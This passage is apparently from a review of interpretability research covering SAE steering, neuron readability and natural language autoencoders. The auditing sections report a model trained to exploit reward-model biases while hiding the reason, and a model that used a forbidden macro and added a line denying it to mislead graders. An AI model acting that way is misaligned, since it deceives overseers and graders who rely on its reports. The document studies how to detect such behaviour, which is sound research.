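| SAE, Arad and colleagues, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The reported improvement is two- to threefold, but the filter produced only part of it. At layer 31, most of the gain was present before any filtering, so that part must come from other differences in the set-up. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, whereas the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500 concepts.

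Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the published labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag each post by topic. They paired each latent with each tag and measured how well the share of a post's tokens that activate the latent predicts the tag. After dropping rare tags and latents with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best pairs from each forum. On several forums, steering with these latents matched the LoRA score from AxBench, though prompting still did better.

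This procedure keeps only tags with a well-matched latent, but someone who wants to steer toward a particular concept may not find a latent that matches it well. The result is therefore more informative about what latents mean than about how well steering works for a chosen concept. Dropping the test of the latents' effect on the output lowered the steering scores only modestly, so a latent that closely tracks a tag usually also pushes the model toward that topic. Jørgensen and Hansen think steering is less useful in products than in research, and call it "controlled damage" to the model.

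It is still difficult to choose which latents to steer with. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour are not the best set for steering. Latents whose directions resemble a linear probe's steer about as well, which suggests adding together the several latents that a concept has split into. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of latents at layer 20 of a nine-billion-parameter model did not respond at any strength tested, compared with 46% at layer 36.

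### Task scores and the reality of features

A probe on one latent could fail even if the dictionary contained exactly the model's features. The model might have no single feature for harmful intent and instead judge it from thirty others, such as violence, secrecy and dangerous chemicals. A linear probe would still do well, because it can add up the thirty directions. Smith and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for their result. They also list possible faults in the dictionary, which may lack the right latents or have learned distorted ones. It may also have latents for misleading clues that are as clean as those for the real signs of harm. Their experiment could not separate these explanations.

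The same is true of the other negative results. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even the model's true features might help a probe only slightly. The perfect dictionary that Chanin built for synthetic data did worse than 11 imperfect ones on one of SAEBench's tests. And the "primary" latent could correspond to a real feature of the input even though it is useless for steering, since a model has to represent many things about a text besides what it will write next.

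Success on these tasks is no more conclusive than failure. Word counts detected the AxBench concepts nearly as well as the best methods without using anything inside the model, and dictionaries with random directions do almost as well as real ones on sparse probing. Good detection reaches only level 2, accessibility, on the six-level scale of Shi and colleagues. Steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but a direction that ReFT-r1 has optimized for that purpose can do so whether or not the model ordinarily uses it. If researchers select latents by their effect on the output, they should expect to find a large effect.

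### Concepts that nobody named in advance

In all of these tasks, the researcher starts with a concept and uses the dictionary to work with it. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are poorly suited to this. (Peng and two of these colleagues later wrote *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*.) An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain any information about a concept that isn't already in the activation. Prompting has an even larger advantage in steering, because developers train language models to follow instructions. But a probe needs labels and a prompt has to describe the concept, so neither can supply a list of concepts to somebody who doesn't know what to look for.

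Their main example is hypothesis generation, based on another 2025 study led by Movva. A researcher has texts and an outcome, such as news headlines and their click counts, and wants to know which properties of the texts predict the outcome. An SAE trained on representations of the texts provides a few thousand candidates, and a language model describes each one. For headlines, these included latents for protest, economic inequality and "how to" questions. For speeches in the US Congress, where the outcome was the speaker's party, there were latents for tax cuts for the wealthy, complaints that Congress had done nothing, and people named Katie or Kathryn.

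The example of the person named Katie shows why such a list is only a start. If a researcher tests 5,000 latents and accepts any whose link with the outcome would arise by chance one time in a hundred, about 50 will pass by chance, so the accepted latents need testing on new texts. That test can confirm that complaints about inaction predict a speaker's party even if the language model doesn't use such a direction. Hypothesis generation therefore needs latents that people can understand and that vary with the texts, but it doesn't depend on step 4 or step 5 of the argument.

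The division between known and unknown concepts fits most of the evidence, but there are exceptions for known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a case in which ablating latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data were scarce. Peng and colleagues mention further positive results.

Simple methods can also make discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences, and its activations often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, an established set of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Three language models, by majority vote, judged a quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000 to be wrong. But ordinary logistic regression could pick out the mislabelled sentences too. In another data set, a latent for punctuation revealed that texts by ChatGPT usually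 ended in a full stop and those by people in a space. The researchers could have learned the same thing by running a logistic regression on millions of tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. The SAE's advantage is that it provides several separate clues at once, whereas a classifier combines everything it uses into one direction.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

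The hardest test of discovery is finding out what is wrong with a model without being told. In a 2025 study led by Samuel Marks, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective for others to find. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) audited a version of it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They describe this version as a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that tries to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases while hiding the reason.

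SAEs had given limited help with this audit before. Anthropic later gave the audit to AI agents, which succeeded with an SAE trained on the same text as the model. They failed with an SAE whose training text lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE may have worked as an elaborate search engine for the incriminating documents. Such a tool would be of little use if the problem had no obvious source in the training data.

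In their own test, they trained an SAE only on general text, and it did not reliably help the agents under any conditions. It had latents for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general concept of bias in reward models. The rule of thumb from the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, that a concept gets its own latent only if it is common enough in the SAE's training text, would predict this failure. This is a serious limit for auditing, where the concepts that matter may be rare.

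### Explanations in words instead of latents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offered a rival that keeps the autoencoder and drops the dictionary. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the text and has to produce the original activation. The pair trains to minimize the average of

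|h − AR(z)|²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The bottleneck is at most about 500 tokens of text instead of a few active latents.

A newly copied verbalizer writes nonsense because it was never trained to take an activation in place of a word. The team therefore first trains both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of ordinary text, which raises explained variance to between 0.3 and 0.4. The reconstructor then learns directly from its errors, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation and becomes more likely to write those that led to a better reconstruction. A penalty keeps its language from drifting too far. By the end of training, explained variance was between 0.6 and 0.8.

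Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in the audit, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the hidden objective in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful attempt, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found that the NLA's text described this as a known bias of reward models.

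The NLA clearly outperformed the SAE, but the comparison was uneven. The NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the Oxford documents, while the SAE learned only from general text. The team had also revised its grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. An NLA trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models. When agents could search the first-stage training text, which contained the invented documents, the search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

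Anthropic has used both tools on models before release. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, testers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. NLA texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph built from SAE latents supported this hypothesis. In the graph, a latent for numbers ending in 91 was active from the original question onward and outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on that model, includes a case found with an NLA. The model had used a macro, a kind of code shortcut, against its instructions, and added a line to its program denying it. The NLA's text described that line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

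### Doubts that both methods share

NLA texts contain many false statements. For example, they may quote phrases that do not occur in the prompt, or name a king when the prompt mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the prompt. The error rate is unknown for claims about the model's thinking, such as that it was thinking about a grader, because there is no text to check them against.

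As with SAEs, good reconstruction does not show that an NLA's explanation matches what later layers use. NLAs add a further risk because the verbalizer is a complete language model, so it could infer something from the activation that the original model never inferred. An SAE's simple encoder has much less capacity to do this.

The team looked for hidden codes in the NLA's text by paraphrasing it, shuffling its points and translating it into French. None of these changes hurt the reconstruction much, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. They also tested whether editing an explanation changes the model's behaviour as expected. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they edited the NLA's text to be about a mouse, ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs.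 This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text left the rhyme unchanged. The evidence that NLA texts describe causes of the model's behaviour is therefore about as mixed as the evidence for latents.

An NLA also takes more compute than an SAE. It writes hundreds of tokens about every activation, which makes it impractical for reading transcripts of more than about ten thousand tokens or for monitoring a model throughout its training. An SAE could plausibly do both. Anthropic has continued to work on SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June, a month after the NLA paper, presents a new "turn-averaged" design.

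## Whether the model's own parts are better units than a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and natural language autoencoders are all models trained to describe another model, and it is often hard to tell which of the two a finding is about. Some researchers avoid this problem by working with the network's own weights and neurons. They train networks whose parts are easy to interpret, split the weights of an ordinary network into simpler pieces, or return to studying ordinary neurons with better tools.

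### Networks trained to be readable

A few months before *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues tried changing the activation function in a transformer's MLP layers. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), they replaced the usual function with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with nearly all of the total going to the largest values. The function then multiplies each value by its share. With four neurons, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to 0.25 each. Strong neurons suppress weak ones, so spreading a feature thinly over many neurons greatly weakens it. The proportion of neurons for which the researchers could quickly form a hypothesis rose from about 35% to 60%.

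The transformers also predicted text less well. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm, which shifts a list of values to an average of zero and rescales it to a fixed size. But the LayerNorm also restores weak, spread-out signals. The values (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) leave the SoLU as about (0.18, −0.07, 0.18, −0.07), a tenth as strong as the first example, yet the LayerNorm turns both into (1, −1, 1, −1). Elhage and colleagues warned that the design might make some features easier to read while hiding others more deeply. They counted the initial drop in performance as moderate evidence for superposition. If the layers had had a neuron for every feature, discouraging spread-out activity should have made prediction only slightly worse.

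In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero. A neuron with a few connections can't collect a feature from hundreds of places or write it to hundreds of others.

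They tested the transformers on simple choices between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many parts as they could, replacing each with its average activation, while keeping the loss on the task below a set limit. The sparse transformers' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary transformers with the same overall loss on code.

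In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues inferred that a long list would dilute this average, and the transformer did fail to close the outer bracket on longer lists. They had not fitted their account to such lists, so this is evidence at level 6, mechanistic faithfulness, though for a very small task.

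A weight-sparse transformer needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary one of equal ability, and the researchers had not found a way to keep circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained maps between a sparse transformer and an existing ordinary one, so that a change in the first could carry over to the second. But a sparse transformer used this way is again a second model, separate from the ordinary one. The circuits therefore show that developers can avoid tangled parts by using far more compute, but they do not show whether ordinary language models have more features than dimensions.

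### Splitting the weights

A network's activations change with the input, but its weights do not. Parameter decomposition writes the weights as a sum of pieces, chosen so that only a few matter on any one input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, the 2025 paper that introduced "compressed computation", presented the first version. Its researchers, several of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, set three requirements. The pieces must add up to the original weights, few of them should be needed on any input, and each should be simple, meaning that it uses few directions.

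The triangle of features from the toy models is an example. The matrix W has three columns, one for each feature's direction in a two-dimensional layer. W is the sum of three matrices, each of which keeps one column and has zeros elsewhere. If only the first feature is active, the columns kept in the second and third matrices are multiplied by zero, so removing those matrices has no effect. The sum gives three pieces for a two-dimensional layer without requiring a sparse code for its activations.

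The method finds such pieces in a trained network by using gradients to estimate how much each piece affects the output. It then runs the network with only the most influential pieces and adjusts the pieces until the output matches the full network's. This recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models. But every piece was as large as the whole network, so the method required a lot of computation, and the results depended heavily on the settings.

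Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made it cheaper in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Each of their pieces belongs to a single weight matrix, reads the input along one direction and writes along another. A small extra network estimates how important each piece is on a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays, and one with g = 0 can be present in any amount, so the output has to be right in either case. Training also penalizes high values of g. The random numbers matter because two pieces with opposite effects could both look unimportant if researchers only ever deleted them together. Keeping different amounts of each exposes the effects.

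A neuron is a special case of such a piece, since it reads along its input weights and writes along its output weights. Parameter decomposition can therefore test whether neurons or some other division of the same weights are the better units. In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire applied a method of this kind, called VPD, to a language model's parameters. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, points out that VPD found fewer live pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If those layers computed many more features than they have neurons, one would expect more pieces than neurons.

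That count is evidence against step 2 (more features than dimensions) for MLP layers, but it may be too low because few training inputs need a rare piece. Dictionaries often lack latents for rare concepts for the same reason. Parameter decomposition still relies on step 3 (few features active at once). If two features always occur together, nothing in the training separates them, so they can share a piece just as they would share a latent. Infinitely many sets of pieces add up to the true weights, so a correct sum doesn't guarantee that the pieces are the right ones.

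### The car circuit reread

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at Goodfire, went further in an October 2026 essay and argued that ordinary neurons had been readable all along. Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. It begins with the evidence that turned the field away from neurons.

*Zoom In* described a clean car detector in InceptionV1 whose signal spread over several neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. This is superposition only if the network stores the car signal across those neurons and recovers it later. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. The car circuit was the only one of its kind that Cammarata and Olah published, and Cammarata knows of none from anyone else.

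*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, reports the essay's alternative explanation that the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera. A car seen from the front activates them for the same reason a dog's face does, and the signal then continues into separate circuits for cars and dogs. On this reading, the network was combining "car" with "facing forward", as networks ordinarily do to build complex features from simple ones.

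The cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, gets a similar explanation. It responds to V shapes, such as a fox's pointed face, a jet of flame or the spray from a fireboat, and round shapes suppress it. *Zoom In* had rejected a shared visual pattern based on its synthesised images. According to 高, Cammarata now blames the way those images were made. An algorithm that searches for the strongest possible response adds anything else that raises it, including fur and whiskers, because InceptionV1's training photographs contain so many animals. Cammarata's newer method keeps the search close to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looks at what suppresses a neuron.

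The missing readout is the stronger of these two points, because superposition requires a readout and anyone with the weights can look for one. The V shape is easier to doubt, because a person who looks at enough photographs can often find a shape that the photographs have in common. A better test would use drawings that vary the shape and the object separately, like the drawn curves that confirmed the curve detectors.

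Neither point refutes all the evidence from InceptionV1. Gorton found latents for curve angles that no single neuron covers. Neighbouring curve neurons might represent such an angle jointly, without the angle having its own feature, but even then some information would lie in combinations of neurons.

### Wider evidence from image models

Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements meant to help deep networks learn. The size and training data stayed the same, but 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were now easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks the original network's deeper layers trained poorly, and that weak tools made the resulting neurons look harder to interpret than they were.

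A readable last layer is a weak test by itself. InceptionV1 sorts images into about 1,000 categories and its last layer has 1,024 neurons, so the layer has little need to store more features than it has dimensions. Cammarata ran a more informative test, training versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found them readable throughout. In the smaller versions, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. The smaller networks seem to have merged related features, whereas the toy models of Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network short of neurons should pack unrelated rare features together.

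Cammarata ran a more extreme version, cutting an early layer, 3b, from 480 neurons to ten and training the network again from scratch. All ten were still readable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for different angles, and two others covered a wide range of round shapes. But curves occur in nearly every photograph, and in the toy models, features that are active most of the time don't go into superposition. The experiment therefore cut neurons where the theory predicts the least mixing. Rare, specialised features in a later layer would be a fairer test.

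Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and adds related meanings, which then lead to others. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In an image model, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers came to respond to other yellow things, then round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic.

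A weakness of this explanation is that enough small steps can connect almost any two concepts. Researchers can test it by following a neuron through training, because the intermediate meanings should appear before the distant ones. Cammarata says that they do in every case examined so far. Researchers can also compare the two accounts by retraining the network from different random weights. Arbitrary pairings should change from run to run, whereas chains of related meanings should produce similar pairings more often than chance.

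Mixed neurons can have causes other than superposition, and not all of those causes make neurons good units. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists three: perpendicular features that are rotated relative to the neurons, features that a network represents nonlinearly, and combinations of simpler properties that have no feature of their own. The new reading of the car circuit resembles the third.

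### Neurons in large language models

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues' rater could not form a hypothesis about the median neuron in their one-layer transformer. That year, Cammarata worked on an OpenAI project that could explain only about 1.7% of neurons, by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main function, often with minor related ones. Cammarata estimates that about 7% more have two related functions and that 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

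A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in most recent language models multiply two weighted sums of the input x:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU, so the first factor, called the gate, is close to zero unless g·x is positive. The second factor can have either sign. If g·x = 2 and u·x = −1.5, then a is about 1.76 × (−1.5) = −2.6, and the neuron adds −2.6 times its output direction to the residual stream. A positive a would push the residual stream the opposite way. Researchers therefore describe positive and negative activations separately, which by itself makes some neurons look less mixed than they did with one description for both.

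Cammarata says the 90% also depends on other choices. Including weaker activations brings in more related meanings: a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people associated with him. The tools can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to respond to several unrelated things because the tool looked only at the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. Cammarata offers the percentage only as a rough indication, and it can't be compared directly with the 1.7% because the language model, the tools and the criterion have all changed.

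In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed with experiments on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme values, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

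Tigges and colleagues then asked what each neuron does in those cases. They traced which earlier parts of the model drive the neuron and how later parts use its output, rather than comparing only the texts that activate it, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, but found few modes even in those.

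AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- The description was also used to predict the neuron's activation token by token. Where the neuron fires strongly, putting these predictions in place of the real values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.
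- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% accuracy is less impressive in practice than it sounds. Suppose that a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 100, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. Among 10,000 passages, the judge correctly picks out 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires strongly but also picks out 495 of the others, so about five out of six of its picks are wrong. Random text also makes the test easier, since few random passages come near the neuron's subject. Passages that loosely fit the description but don't make the neuron fire would be harder to judge.

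The simulation is much stronger evidence, because a vague description could not supply the right values at the right tokens. It reaches level 4 (substitution) for one neuron at a time. It doesn't show how well the model would run if simulations replaced thousands of neurons at once, because their errors could add up.

Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic studied neurons by their outputs instead of the inputs that activate them. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron fires both on a question about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of a Gospel. These inputs have nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. An automatic description of the neuron's inputs did not mention "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

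They also revisited the two other observations that had counted against neurons. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Making Llama get a fact wrong usually did require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

Neurons perform about as unevenly as dictionaries on practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and outputs, without training anything. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and better than many dictionaries have, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.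 The researchers also used neurons to study "unlearning" methods, most of which seemed to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

### How many neurons a model needs

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose.

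| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token. For the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of the same model, the target is 10 to 150 active latents. This comparison is too favourable to dictionaries, because their reconstructions can disturb the model by more than 2.9%. Even so, accounting for everything the model does on one token would require reading far more neurons than latents.

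Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when more of its neurons are counted. The 7.8% implied by the headline figure excludes the neurons of a shared expert, which is active on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. inneratom-ai calculated that with these neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share it needs to 12%, which is still small.

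The mixture-of-experts design may itself make neurons more selective. In two other models of this type, the experts' neurons fired on an unusually narrow range of tokens. But the neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens. No one has run this test on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

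Toy models support the same conclusion. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, extended the experiments of Elhage and colleagues to networks with several experts. With the same total number of weights, an ordinary network stored more than one feature per dimension, while networks with experts stored close to one. The ordinary network reconstructed its inputs more accurately, though the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. These small networks only store features, so they can't establish whether the same is true of language models. Cammarata reports that mixture-of-experts and ordinary language models look about equally readable, and Qwen3-32B has no experts.

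For a particular task, far fewer neurons may be enough. In November 2025, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that about 100 MLP neurons could control a language model's subject-verb agreement. inneratom-ai credits this work with showing that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful. In the earlier circuits built by Marks and colleagues, about 100 latents did most of a task, while 1,500 neurons did only half of it. One likely reason for the difference is that Marks and colleagues counted the coordinates of each layer's output as neurons, while the Transluce team used the hidden units inside the MLPs. Only the hidden units pass through an activation function one by one, so only they have a privileged basis.

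### Objections, and a view in between

Cammarata's essay attracted much more attention than interpretability research usually gets, and some of the reaction was sceptical. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the responses that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies theoretical approaches to AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

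Potts's charge applies more to the essay than to the experiments that Tigges and colleagues published three weeks after the article. Hilton's objection still applies to the experiments, because correct labels for all 286,000 neurons that Gemma 3 needs on a token would not explain how those neurons produce the next token, just as a list of a program's variables would not explain the program. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

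Another objection, made in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), is that descriptions that work on ordinary text are not enough, because interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected. The post suggests testing descriptions on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour any better than reading the prompt does. Dictionaries face the same problem, as the error-filled graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku's response to scrambled text showed.

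Linsefors takes a position between the two camps, arguing that language models compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. One argument is that if features overlapped everywhere, interference would build up at every step, and correcting it would probably use more of the network than the overlap saved. Another is that the residual stream needs compression far more. The largest Gemma 3 model, for example, has about 1.3 million MLP neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 5,376 dimensions.

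Given these numbers, readable neurons don't remove superposition. If even one neuron in 100 writes something that no other neuron writes, the residual stream has to carry more than 13,000 different things in 5,376 dimensions, so their directions must overlap (step 2 of the argument). The more distinct meanings researchers find among the neurons, the more crowded the residual stream must be. Many of the dictionaries described so far, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, were trained on the residual stream, which has no neurons to read instead.

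Linsefors limits the claim to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything. The constructions by Hänni and colleagues prove that computing in superposition is possible, but not that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks for a trained language model. Linsefors also doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice.

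### What would settle the dispute

The findings bear on different steps of the argument for dictionaries, and most of them would overturn a step only for certain layers.

| Finding | Step it challenges | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The car signal in InceptionV1 has no readout | 2 (more features than dimensions), by removing evidence for it | A search through many circuits for signals that a network spreads out and later recovers |
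| Small image models merge related concepts | 2, where neurons are scarce | The same squeeze on rare features, repeated from several random starts |
| VPD finds fewer live pieces than neurons | 2, for MLP layers | Decompositions trained on enough text to include rare pieces |
| Larger models need more neurons per token | 3 (few active at once), if neurons are the units | A count of how many neurons do separate jobs on the same token |
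| Latents respond more broadly than neurons | 4 (a sparse decomposition recovers features) | A comparison on one layer, at equal accuracy, against known properties of the input |
| Descriptions of neurons predict and simulate their activity | 5 (the model computes with what the dictionary recovers) | Predictions about interventions that nobody used to write the descriptions |

According to 高's account of Cammarata's essay, SAE latents responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. Cammarata suspects that the features SAEs seem to untangle are products of the method. But a broad latent can also be correct. The Arabic latent of Bricken and colleagues, for example, covers a whole script to which 27 neurons contribute. Whether the one latent or the 27 neurons are the better units depends on what later layers use.

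The comparison for step 5 matters most, because neurons have an initial advantage there. They are parts of the model, so an account in terms of neurons has no reconstruction error and can't replace the model's method with another, as an unfaithful transcoder can. But later layers receive only the sum of the neurons' outputs. If those layers mostly respond to directions that many neurons produce together, a list of neurons could be accurate and still miss the units that matter.

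A fair test would compare neurons, latents, weight pieces and random directions on the same language model and the same tasks. Researchers would use each kind of unit to write an explanation of how the model does the tasks, all with the same length limit, and then use each explanation to predict the effects of interventions on new text. The test should include random directions because dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights have done well on automated interpretability scores, and descriptions of neurons could benefit from the same weakness in the scoring. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim, which would check how many neurons have one job but not whether those jobs explain what the model does.
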